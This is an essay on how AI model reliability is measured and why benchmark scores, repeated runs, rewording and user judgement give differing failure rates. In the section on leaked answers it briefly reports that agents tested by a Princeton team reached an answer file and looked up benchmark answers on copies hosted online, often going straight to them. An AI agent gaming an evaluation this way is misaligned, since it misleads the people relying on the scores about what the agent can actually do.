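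The publisher can estimate the failure rate much more precisely. With 50 failures in 1,000 tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 3.8% to 6.5%. But that precision applies only to tasks like the benchmark's, not to Mara's.

### Averages over requests, tasks and users

Even people who share a log of every failure can compute different rates from it. This example covers a month's use by Tom, Mara and a third invented user, Priya, a programmer who gives the model long jobs. A task fails only if its final result is wrong, so a wrong response that somebody fixes along the way doesn't count as a task failure.

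| | Responses | Wrong responses | Tasks | Failed tasks | Task failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 100 | 2 | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Mara | 200 | 27 | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Priya | 700 | 21 | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 13 | |

The failure rate is 5% averaged over responses (50 of 1,000) and 13% averaged over tasks (13 of 100). Averaged over the three users, whose individual rates are 4%, 40% and 10%, it is 18%. All three had at least one failed task, so 100% of users were affected.

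Priya sent 70% of the requests, so the average over requests mostly reflects her results. Tom brought half of the tasks, which pulls the average over tasks towards his 4%. Mara has the worst experience of the three, but she brought the fewest tasks and so has the least influence on the task average. If she stopped using the model, both averages would improve without anyone's experience getting better.

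A provider that monitors its traffic will naturally report an average over tasks, like the 5%. A survey that gives each respondent one vote, like the one by Warren and colleagues, is closer to an average over users, like the 18%. When the two disagree, the first thing to compare is their denominators. The average over tasks suits a manager estimating how much work will need redoing, and the average over users suits someone asking what a typical new customer will experience. Neither is a good forecast for Mara, who has her own failure rate.

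### Where the arithmetic breaks

The calculations above treat failures as independent. That may be close enough for separate questions in new chats, but in a long job the model can carry an early mistake forward, as in Mara's follow-up questions, or notice and repair it. Sinha and colleagues say their formula assumes that the chance of success at each step is constant and independent, and that the model never corrects itself. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

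Much of the evidence comes from METR, which records how often AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps) succeed on tasks that take people anything from seconds to many hours. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) showed that a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. An agent would then have a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour should succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks, because doubling the length squares the chance of success.

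Ord gave up the idea in February 2026. A more flexible curve, fitted to the same kind of data, implied that for every model the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord notes that agents would then do better than the half-life model predicts on very long tasks and worse on short ones. The length of task that an agent can finish 99% of the time would probably be shorter than the half-life model predicts. Two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates of that length that differ by a factor of 20, so such a curve is not enough evidence to promise a user 99% success.

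The apparent fall in risk may come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord had warned in a footnote to the first paper. Suppose half of all jobs have a 1% chance of failing at each step and the other half have a 10% chance. The average risk at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, 82% of the easy jobs are still running but only 12% of the hard ones, so the average risk at the next step is 2.2%. The average has more than halved although no job has become safer, which is the beta-binomial effect with jobs in place of users.

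*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) proves that no curve of success against task length can show that the risk falls within a task, since a suitable mixture of tasks with constant or even rising risk would produce the same curve. Tasks do seem to differ a lot. According to an analysis the paper cites, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

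To study errors within a task, Ruiqi Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, 100 chains of simple arithmetic with checkable steps. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps, and the model attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when the task continued to 48. If the risk per step had been constant, at least 76% of the long runs should have been right through all 48 steps, which is more than were right through the first 24.

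A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop at greater lengths. The longer tasks had longer lists of numbers in their prompts, which accounted for most of the drop in Qwen3-8B and about half in gpt-oss-20b. Neither is a leading model and arithmetic chains aren't office work, so the size of the drop won't carry over to Priya's jobs. But the drop is a good reason not to estimate reliability on long tasks by raising the success rate on short tasks to a power.

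Mistakes can also cause more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total and inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected, which is encouraging because most leading models now work that way.

Models also recover from some of their errors, which reduces failures. If a 20-step job has a 2% error rate per step but the model repairs half of its errors, the effective rate is 1% and the job succeeds 82% of the time instead of 67%. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,403 errors by agents using computers and websites. The agents recovered without help from 54.8% of errors in a set of mainly desktop tasks and 32.8% in a set of web tasks, usually within two or three steps. In *GTAGym*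 (2026), which tests models on video-game tasks, models recovered from 31.7% of first errors within ten decisions.

Recovering from only some errors may not help much. In runs with errors, Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Agents probably recover and finish more often on easier tasks, so these figures don't isolate the effect of recovery. Still, they suggest that users shouldn't expect an agent to complete a task just because it fixed one mistake.

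*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model of a 100-step run, with invented probabilities, to illustrate how much recovery could matter. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without any recovery, about 10% of runs survive. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to examine 95 real failed runs. In 72% of them, it found evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed, and in most of those no agent acted on that evidence.

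The design of the system around the model also affects reliability. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that split a task into the smallest possible steps so that it could keep errors at each step from spreading. Under the simple formula, a 50% chance of finishing a million steps would require fewer than one uncorrected error per 1.4 million steps.

The time a task takes a person doesn't always predict how well a model will do it. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on tasks grouped by how long they take a person. In software engineering, the average share of the work completed fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Two users who each delegate "two-hour jobs" could therefore see very different drops in performance. For Priya, an investigator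 should count failures on whole jobs of the kind and length she delegates, and use the compounding formula only as a first guess.

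## Check what the benchmark score leaves out

A score can mislead even people who agree on the tasks and on what counts as failure. Suppose two models both score 90%. The consistent model always fails the same tenth of the tasks and always passes the rest. The erratic model has a 10% chance of failing any task each time it tries. You can't tell them apart from a test that runs each task only once.

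Repeated attempts can distinguish an erratic model, which has a 90% chance of success on every attempt, from a consistent one, which always solves the same 90% of tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Chen and colleagues used pass@k in 2021 to test models that write code, and Yao and colleagues used pass^k in 2024 to test customer-service agents. For the erratic model, pass@5 is 1 − 0.1⁵, or almost 100%, and pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or 59%. For the consistent model, both are 90%, because it gets the same result each time it attempts a task.

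| | Consistent model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in five attempts (pass@5) | 90% | 99.999% |
| Five successes in five attempts (pass^5) | 90% | 59% |
| Failed tasks that fail again on a second try | All | One in ten |

Mara can learn to work around the consistent model. If it gets every depreciation question wrong and nothing else, she can do depreciation herself and will see no more failures. This works only if she finds out that those answers were wrong and can recognise in advance the kind of question it gets wrong. She can't work around the erratic model this way, because it may get a question wrong on Tuesday that it got right on Monday. A colleague who tries the same question may get a correct answer and doubt her complaint.

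One advantage of the erratic model is that asking again can correct a mistake. If Mara asks it each question three times, at least two of the answers will be right 97% of the time. A programmer who can test its code automatically will almost always get a working version within five attempts. The consistent model repeats its mistake when asked again, which may make the mistake more convincing. Tom never plans the same trip twice or looks for a pattern, so the two models are equally good for him, since about one request in ten fails with either.

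The last row of the table suggests a test that takes little effort. If an investigator reruns 100 failed tasks, the consistent model will fail all 100 again, and the erratic model will fail about 10. Real models will fail some number between these two.

Estimating pass^5 itself takes more runs. The unbiased estimate, which *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* uses for rewordings, is the share of all possible sets of five runs in which every run succeeded. If 8 of 10 runs of a task succeeded, that share is C(8,5) / C(10,5) = 56 / 252, or 22%. Calculating 0.8⁵ instead gives 33%, and this method overestimates pass^5 on average.

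### Twelve measures of how agents behave

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the most thorough attempt to measure what accuracy omits. They tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (an earlier draft covered 14) and measured four dimensions of reliability drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool breaks or someone rewords the request. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows. They tried to keep these measures independent of accuracy, so they use "reliability" to mean something different from the probability that a service will do what is required.

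The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web research and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent deals with simulated airline customers. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, and in other runs they gave tools a 20% chance of failing or changed the format of the data. Where they could, they set the models' randomness to zero, so users at ordinary settings may see more variation than the study found.

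Twelve measures cover the four dimensions, and three of them are enough to show the approach. The formula for outcome consistency is

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The consistent model would score 1 and the erratic model about 0.71. With so few runs the measure is slightly generous: a task whose result was a coin toss would average 0.2 over five runs and would approach 0 only over many more.

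Prompt robustness is a ratio:

prompt robustness = accuracy on reworded tasks / accuracy on the original tasks, capped at 1

The score is the pass rate on the reworded tasks divided by the pass rate on the originals, so an agent that passes 72% of the reworded tasks and 80% of the originals scores 0.9. Since the formula compares averages, an agent could fail ten tasks it passed before the rewording, pass ten it had failed, and still score a perfect 1.

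For calibration, the researchers asked each agent how confident it was after finishing a task. They grouped tasks with similar confidence into bins and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of tasks that succeeded:

calibration = 1 − the sum over all bins of (share of tasks in the bin) × |success rate − average confidence|

Say an agent is 90% confident about 60 of 100 tasks and gets 54 of them right. It is 80% confident about the other 40 and gets 20 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is zero for the first group and 0.3 for the second. The second group makes up 0.4 of the tasks, so calibration is 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.88.

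Good calibration doesn't always help a user. An agent that reports 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but Mara still can't tell which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure discrimination too. They pair each task an agent passed with each one it failed and calculate the fraction of pairs in which it was more confident about the task it passed, which would be about 0.5 if it were guessing.

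Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily while the overall reliability index rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks that they had completed on another attempt. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination on GAIA has not, and in some of the newest models it is worse. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many were sensitive to rewording.

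### How far to trust the reliability index

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the current results. In late November 2026 its newest models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it did not include Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, the leaders in Epoch's October test. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and the index from 0.69 to 0.87.

The reliability and accuracy scales aren't comparable, so those ranges are weaker support than they seem for the claim that reliability lags behind accuracy. The reliability index is a plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Every agent on the tracker already scores between 0.84 and 0.99 for robustness, so a third of the index has little room to rise. An agent can also score well for consistency by failing steadily. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 for outcome consistency,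 not far below the 0.85 of the most accurate agent. One agent that passes 27.6% of its tasks has a higher index (0.76) than another that passes 52.8% (0.73), though few users would call the first more reliable.

The ranking also depends on the equal weights, which Rabanser and colleagues describe as a default that others may want to change. The agent with the highest index ranks third on outcome consistency, so someone who mainly needs repeatable results might choose a different one. The researchers leave safety out of the index because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%.

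These measures are new, and one has already been corrected. The draft's formula for outcome consistency gave a task zero unless all its runs agreed, so a task with four successes in five runs scored the same as one with three. Four outside readers spotted the mistake. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's essay about the draft, *New Paper*, reported consistency scores of 30% to 75%. With the corrected formula, the tracker's scores range from 55% to 87%, but the set of models and the testing software have also changed.

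In the essay, Rabanser and colleagues also consider whether the other measures will matter once accuracy is high enough, since a model that is always right is automatically consistent. They think unattended, high-stakes work would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the other measures stopped mattering, and they doubt that current agents are on course for that. They concede that reliability could improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. If the trend they found continued linearly, agents would reach a perfect reliability score in about three years. They don't expect that, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before.

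For a dispute about a single user's experience, the separate measures are more useful than the index. If Mara says the model "can't make up its mind", the relevant measure is outcome consistency on her kind of question. If she says it is "confidently wrong", the relevant measures are calibration and discrimination.

### The same question in other words

Users rarely repeat a request word for word, so identical reruns may not reproduce what they see. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on several wordings of each question from four benchmarks, with random sampling switched off. A model's average accuracy usually changed by 5 percentage points or less, but its results on individual questions were much less stable.

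On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the researchers graded answers as right, wrong or not attempted. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model, got the same proportion right whether they used its grade on each question's original wording or its most common grade across all wordings. But the two grades differed on 23% of the questions. Someone comparing only the averages would conclude that rewording had no effect.

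Stronger models' grades changed less when questions were reworded. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1's grade on the original wording differed from its most common grade on 3% of questions, though its grade varied across wordings on 15%. Most of the 13 models tested are small or fairly old, so the effect may well be smaller in current ones.

A score can rise while a user's experience gets worse. In the same paper, Faghih and colleagues asked models to write their own rewordings of a factual question before answering it. GPT-3.5's share of right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, which would count as an improvement on a leaderboard that ranks models by right answers. But its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined far fewer questions. A user who preferred "I don't know" to a wrong answer would have found the new method much less reliable.

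*Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, an October 2026 paper from the same University of Maryland group, sorts questions by the share of wordings a model gets right. The paper calls this share the question's accessibility, and the spread of values across a benchmark the model's accessibility profile. Four models in the study were within 2.8 points of each other in accuracy on GSM8K, but the share of questions they solved under every wording differed by as much as 11.1 points (95% interval 8.6 to 13.7).

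Average accuracy can hide differences in how consistently models answer reworded questions. If a model answers a question correctly for a fraction a of its wordings, the chance that it gets at least one of two randomly chosen wordings right is 1 − (1 − a)². The chance that it gets both right is a². These add up to 2a. So if two models have the same average accuracy over all wordings, the one more likely to get at least one of two wordings right is less likely, by the same amount, to get both right.

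With five tries the trade-off is no longer exact, but it is common. The researchers compared 118 pairs of models whose averages were within 2 points, and in 53% of them one model was better at getting at least one of five wordings right and the other at getting all five. The largest case involved two old versions of Llama on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points ahead of Llama 3.1 8B on getting all five right and 9.3 points behind on getting at least one right. A programmer who can test each attempt automatically should prefer Llama 3.1, while someone who acts on every answer unchecked should prefer Llama 3, and a single average would not help either of them choose.

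The study also compared rewording a prompt with repeating it unchanged. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, different wordings produced more disagreement than repeated runs. On TruthfulQA, for example, two runs of Qwen-3 8B disagreed 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it differed. A tester who calculates pass^5 from five identical requests will therefore tend to overstate how often five differently worded requests would all succeed.

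Upgrades can move accuracy and dependability in opposite directions. On MMLU, switching on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised its accuracy by 6.2 points but lowered the share of questions it got right under every wording by 4.4 points, so a user who complained that the new mode was less dependable could have been right. On GSM8K, by contrast, the share of questions solved under every wording grew faster than accuracy each time the researchers moved to a larger model in the same family or switched on reasoning in Qwen3. Users might therefore have noticed a bigger improvement than the gain in accuracy. A language model wrote the rewordings in both studies, and nobody has yet weighted them by how real users phrase their questions.

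Phrasing can also change which mistakes a model makes. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six frontier models on 60 medical cases in which the model had to judge how urgently someone needed care. Across four formats, the models' combined accuracy stayed between 78.7% and 84.4%. More natural phrasing made them more likely to underestimate the urgency when the description was sparse, and to overestimate it when the description included objective signs of illness. Users could therefore reasonably disagree about whether such a model is too cautious or not cautious enough, even though its score hardly changes.

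### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Benchmarks sometimes mark correct answers wrong because the answer key has errors. In 2025 Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including incorrect answers in the key and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Their agents were significantly more accurate on those 26 than on the full set. Most were also better calibrated, since a confident correct answer looks like overconfidence when the key marks it wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve, because an agent that fails an impossible task every time already counts as perfectly consistent.

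Many other benchmarks have faulty questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, estimate that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K are invalid. The annotations they used to test their method mark a higher share as invalid, 88 of 997 questions (about 9%). Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a news article about the work, describes a grader that rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00" because the expected answer was "$5". The article also says that one in twenty benchmarks is invalid, but the paper's 5% refers to questions in GSM8K.

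If 5% of a benchmark's tasks were faulty, that would matter a great deal for a model that scores 95%. Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 tasks, so 50 are faulty and the model fails 50. If all its failures were on faulty tasks, it got every valid task right. If it passed all the faulty tasks, it failed 50 of the 950 valid ones, or 5.3%. Its true failure rate on valid tasks could be anywhere from 0% to 5.3%, so a user like Tom, who thinks the model is better than its score, may be right.

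Faulty questions can also distort rankings. Among the models Truong and colleagues compared on GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-to-last to second after the benchmark was corrected. The risk is greatest on nearly solved benchmarks, where good models fail few valid questions, so faulty questions account for much of the remaining difference between their scores.

To find faulty questions, Truong and colleagues look for ones that strong models fail and weak models pass. If a benchmark measures a single ability, models that get a particular question right should tend to have higher total scores. They flag a question when the models that get it right tend to have lower totals, and an expert then reads it. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions were flawed. The method can also flag valid questions if a benchmark mixes several abilities, so a person still has to decide which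 flagged questions are faulty. It will also miss some faulty questions.

Leaked answers cause errors in the other direction. A benchmark is contaminated if a model has already seen its questions or answers, usually because they were in its training data. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 tasks had leaked and the model passed them all from memory. It would have passed 750 of the other 800, so its score on unfamiliar tasks would be 93.75%, not 95%. An agent with web access can also find the answers during the test. When the Princeton team checked their own software, they found three weaknesses. Agents could access a file containing the correct answers to GAIA tasks, some file paths included the benchmark's name, and agents could look up the answers on websites that hosted copies. In many cases agents had gone straight to one of those copies. The team has since fixed all three weaknesses.

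Contamination is hard to prove from scores alone. In the rewording study by Faghih and colleagues, all 13 models scored lower on average when GSM8K questions were reworded, with drops of 3.3 to 6.4 points. Memorised wording would produce this pattern, but so would a few rewordings that accidentally changed the question. Human checkers confirmed 92% to 98% of the rewordings they examined, depending on the benchmark, so accidental changes remain a possible explanation. New questions of the same kind and difficulty, written after the model's training ended, are a better test of contamination.

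An investigator can estimate the effect of grading errors by having an expert regrade a random sample of both failures and passes. Regrading only the failures would find the mistakes that lowered the score and miss the ones that raised it.

### When a person has to use the answer

All these tests leave out the user. In the Oxford medical study by Bean and colleagues, the models working alone nearly always named a relevant condition, but people using them did so only about a third of the time. The study's design helps show how far to trust that gap and whether a cheaper test could have predicted it.

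Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK worked through up to two scenarios each. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any other source, and collected 600 responses from each group.

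The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people using a model. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the correct course of action. The models alone chose it 56.3% of the time, while people using them chose it at most 44.2% of the time.

The gap between models and people in naming conditions may be somewhat exaggerated. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses weren't penalized, so longer lists had an advantage. People listed only 1.33 conditions on average. When choosing an action, which allowed only one answer, the gap was much smaller, and for Llama 3 it wasn't statistically significant.

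People also had to pick out the good suggestions from the bad. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had chosen from the models' suggestions at random. Inconsistent advice also contributed. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

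The models' scores on a medical benchmark were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the same scenario. The researchers gave the models 236 questions from MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams, and matched the questions to the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded.

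Simulated patients were not much better as a substitute for real ones. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. The simulated results also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. How often simulated patients named a relevant condition in a given scenario was unrelated to how often real people did.

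More recent evidence from clinicians is more encouraging. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians working on difficult kidney cases included the right diagnosis in their top three 37.2% of the time unaided and 57.5% of the time with AI suggestions. Even with the suggestions, they did much worse than GPT-5 alone, which scored 77.1%. The unaided group had no other reference sources, which probably made the benefit look larger. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors who had the usual sources gained little or nothing from a model that outperformed them by 16 percentage points on its own.

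These participants were trained to judge a diagnosis, so the trials don't show how the public would do with current models. But the trials do suggest a way to examine Mara's complaint. An investigator can give the model a few dozen of her questions, each once as she typed it and once with the client's situation fully described. If the model answers her versions incorrectly and the complete ones correctly, the missing information is the likely cause. If it answers both correctly and her final figures are still wrong, the problem arose after she received the answer.

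## Check which errors the user notices

Even when a user and a benchmark agree on the tasks and on what counts as a failure, the user's verdict depends on which errors they notice. Like a radiologist reading a scan, the user has to decide from imperfect evidence whether something is wrong. Signal detection theory, which statisticians and psychologists worked out in the early 1950s, describes such decisions. It treats how well a person can tell wrong answers from right ones and how readily they object as two separate factors.

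A user can object to a wrong answer (a hit), object to a correct answer (a false alarm), accept a wrong answer (a miss) or accept a correct answer. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong answers that the user objects to, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct answers that the user objects to. The user therefore accepts a share 1 − H of the wrong answers and 1 − F of the correct answers.

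In this theory, every answer arouses some suspicion in the reader. Wrong answers arouse more on average, but the distributions for right and wrong answers overlap because a correct answer can sound odd and a wrong one can sound fine. The simplest version assumes both distributions are bell curves of the same width. The reader picks a threshold of suspicion and objects to every answer above it.

Two numbers then describe the reader. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between the peaks, and a positive value means that the reader is reluctant to object:

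d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z, which is built into spreadsheets, turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows why both numbers are needed, using a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One person recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but mistakes 50% of the new ones for old. The first person is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, but d' is 2 for both because their memory is equally good and the second person says "yes" more readily.

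### Two users of the same model

Suppose an alert user and a lenient user read the same 10,000 answers from a model, 5% of which are wrong. The alert user objects to 300 of the 500 wrong answers and 475 of the 9,500 correct ones. The lenient user objects to 100 wrong answers and 95 correct ones.

| | Alert user | Lenient user |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers they object to (H) | 60% | 20% |
| Correct answers they object to (F) | 5% | 1% |
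| Sensitivity (d') | 1.90 | 1.48 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.70 | 1.58 |
| Apparent failure rate | 7.75% | 1.95% |
| Share of objections that are justified | 39% | 51% |

The alert user would say that the model gets about one answer in 13 wrong, and the other user would say about one in 51. Neither figure is close to the true rate of one in 20. Most of the alert user's complaints are mistaken, but this user also catches three times as many of the real errors as the other.

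The alert user is somewhat better at telling wrong answers from right ones, but most of the difference in hit rates comes from their criteria for objecting. If the lenient user kept the same sensitivity but objected to 5% of correct answers, they would catch 44% of the wrong ones.

### Correcting a reported failure rate

An investigator who knows H and F can work back from a user's apparent failure rate to the true one. Call the true rate p and the apparent rate A. The user's objections are hits on the wrong answers plus false alarms on the rest, so

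A = pH + (1 − p)F = F + p(H − F)

Rearranging this gives

p = (A − F) / (H − F)

For the alert user, this is (7.75% − 5%) / (60% − 5%) = 5%. For the lenient user, it is (1.95% − 1%) / (20% − 1%) = 5%. Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction also helps with Mara's case. An investigator who knows her hit and false alarm rates can calculate the model's failure rate on her tasks from how often she objects, instead of assuming that it matches the benchmark's.

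The correction is unstable when H is close to F, which is common. A user who objects almost at random provides almost no information about the model, and dividing by the small difference between H and F magnifies chance variation. Over 1,000 answers, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 3 percentage points for the alert user and 4.5 for the lenient one.

The other is when errors are rare, because most objections are then false alarms and a small mistake in F greatly changes the estimated failure rate. If the alert user's false alarm rate were 3% instead of 5%, the same 7.75% would imply a true failure rate of 8.3%. If it were 7%, the implied failure rate would be 1.4%, and if it were above 7.75%, the formula would give a negative number. Estimating an F of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 answers that are known to be correct. Few investigators will have that many,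 so they should try several plausible values of F and report the range of results.

Measuring H and F requires both wrong and correct answers. If an investigator gives Mara 25 wrong answers and she rejects all of them, she may be an excellent judge, or she may reject everything. According to the encyclopedia, testing only one kind of item is a surprisingly common mistake in research. A complaints file has the same defect because it contains only the answers a user objected to.

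### How readily should a user object?

The best criterion depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. A user should object when the expected cost of accepting the answer is higher than the expected cost of objecting. With two bell curves of equal width, the criterion that minimises the total cost is

best c = ln[ (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ] / d'

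For the alert user, with a d' of 1.90 and a true failure rate of 5%, the best criterion is 1.55 if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. The user would then catch 27% of the wrong answers and object to 0.6% of the correct ones. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best criterion is −0.03, and the user would object to 84% of the wrong answers and 18% of the correct ones. Even with this criterion, which is the best one for those stakes, the user would object to about one answer in five, and about four in five of those objections would be mistaken.

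The formula also shows what losses would justify a user's actual behaviour. The alert user's criterion is best for somebody who loses about five times as much from a miss as from a false alarm, and the lenient user's is best for somebody who loses 1.8 times as much. Mara could lose a client over a wrong tax figure, while Tom loses very little if an email is slightly off, so both may have sensible criteria.

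Objecting to an answer can just mean deciding to look it up, and what the user reports then depends on what they find. Suppose the user who objects to one answer in five checks each of those answers and always reaches the right conclusion. The user no longer counts correct answers as failures, but still misses the wrong answers that looked fine, so the apparent failure rate is 4.2% instead of 21%. It helps to ask a user whether "wrong" means answers they doubted or answers they found to be wrong.

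Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a relevant answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, 13% said they always did, and 11% said they did so when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who wait for something suspicious may skip the check when the only errors are hard to spot. Self-reports also depend on how the question is asked. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, only about 1% said they always checked.

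Base rates matter just as much when the checker is a machine. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests automated tools that look for made-up citations. If 2% of citations are made up, only about 16% of the flags raised by the best independent tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, are right. Bayes' rule in terms of odds shows why:

odds that an objection is justified = odds that an output is wrong × H/F

At a base rate of 2%, the odds that a citation is made up are 1 to 49. For 16% of the flags to be right, H must be about nine times F. The alert user's H is 12 times F, so at the same base rate about 20% of that user's objections would be right. Changing the base rate changes these percentages, but not which checker's objections are more trustworthy, because that depends only on H/F.

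### When errors are rare

So far, H and F have stayed fixed while the failure rate varied, but in people they may change with it. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that it also occurs in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking for road hazards, and describes it as hard to reduce.

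People also tend to miss a particular kind of target more often when it is rare. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Thirty appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted those in only 27% of cases. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains that the effect comes mainly from a shift in the criterion. When targets are rare, observers want more evidence before they report one, so misses rise and false alarms usually fall. Observers also stop searching sooner. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that part of the effect can be motor habit, when observers get used to pressing the "absent" button and press it too fast.

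If the effect carries over to AI answers, users will miss a larger share of the errors as models improve. One reason to expect this is that a person who has read 50 good answers in a row presumably reads the next one less carefully, just as a baggage screener stops searching sooner. But some AI errors are harder to recognize than a knife in a bag. A made-up court case looks real until somebody looks it up, so being quicker to object wouldn't help users much with errors like this, which raise no suspicion.

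Feedback complicates matters even more. In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, including one on road hazards and one on identifying cancerous blood cells, the low-prevalence effect appeared only when observers learned after each trial whether they had been right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the effect reversed: as one category became rarer, people widened it to include items they would previously have left out. Chatbot users seldom learn whether an answer was right, so it is unclear which pattern to expect. Their verdicts will be too generous if they become less vigilant as errors become rare, and too harsh if they start to treat smaller flaws as errors.

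Direct evidence would come from an experiment that varied the share of wrong chatbot answers from, say, 50% to 1% and counted how many of the wrong answers readers caught. Such experiments are hard to find. Studies of error detection usually include far more errors than a good model makes, because otherwise the researchers would need people to check an enormous number of items.

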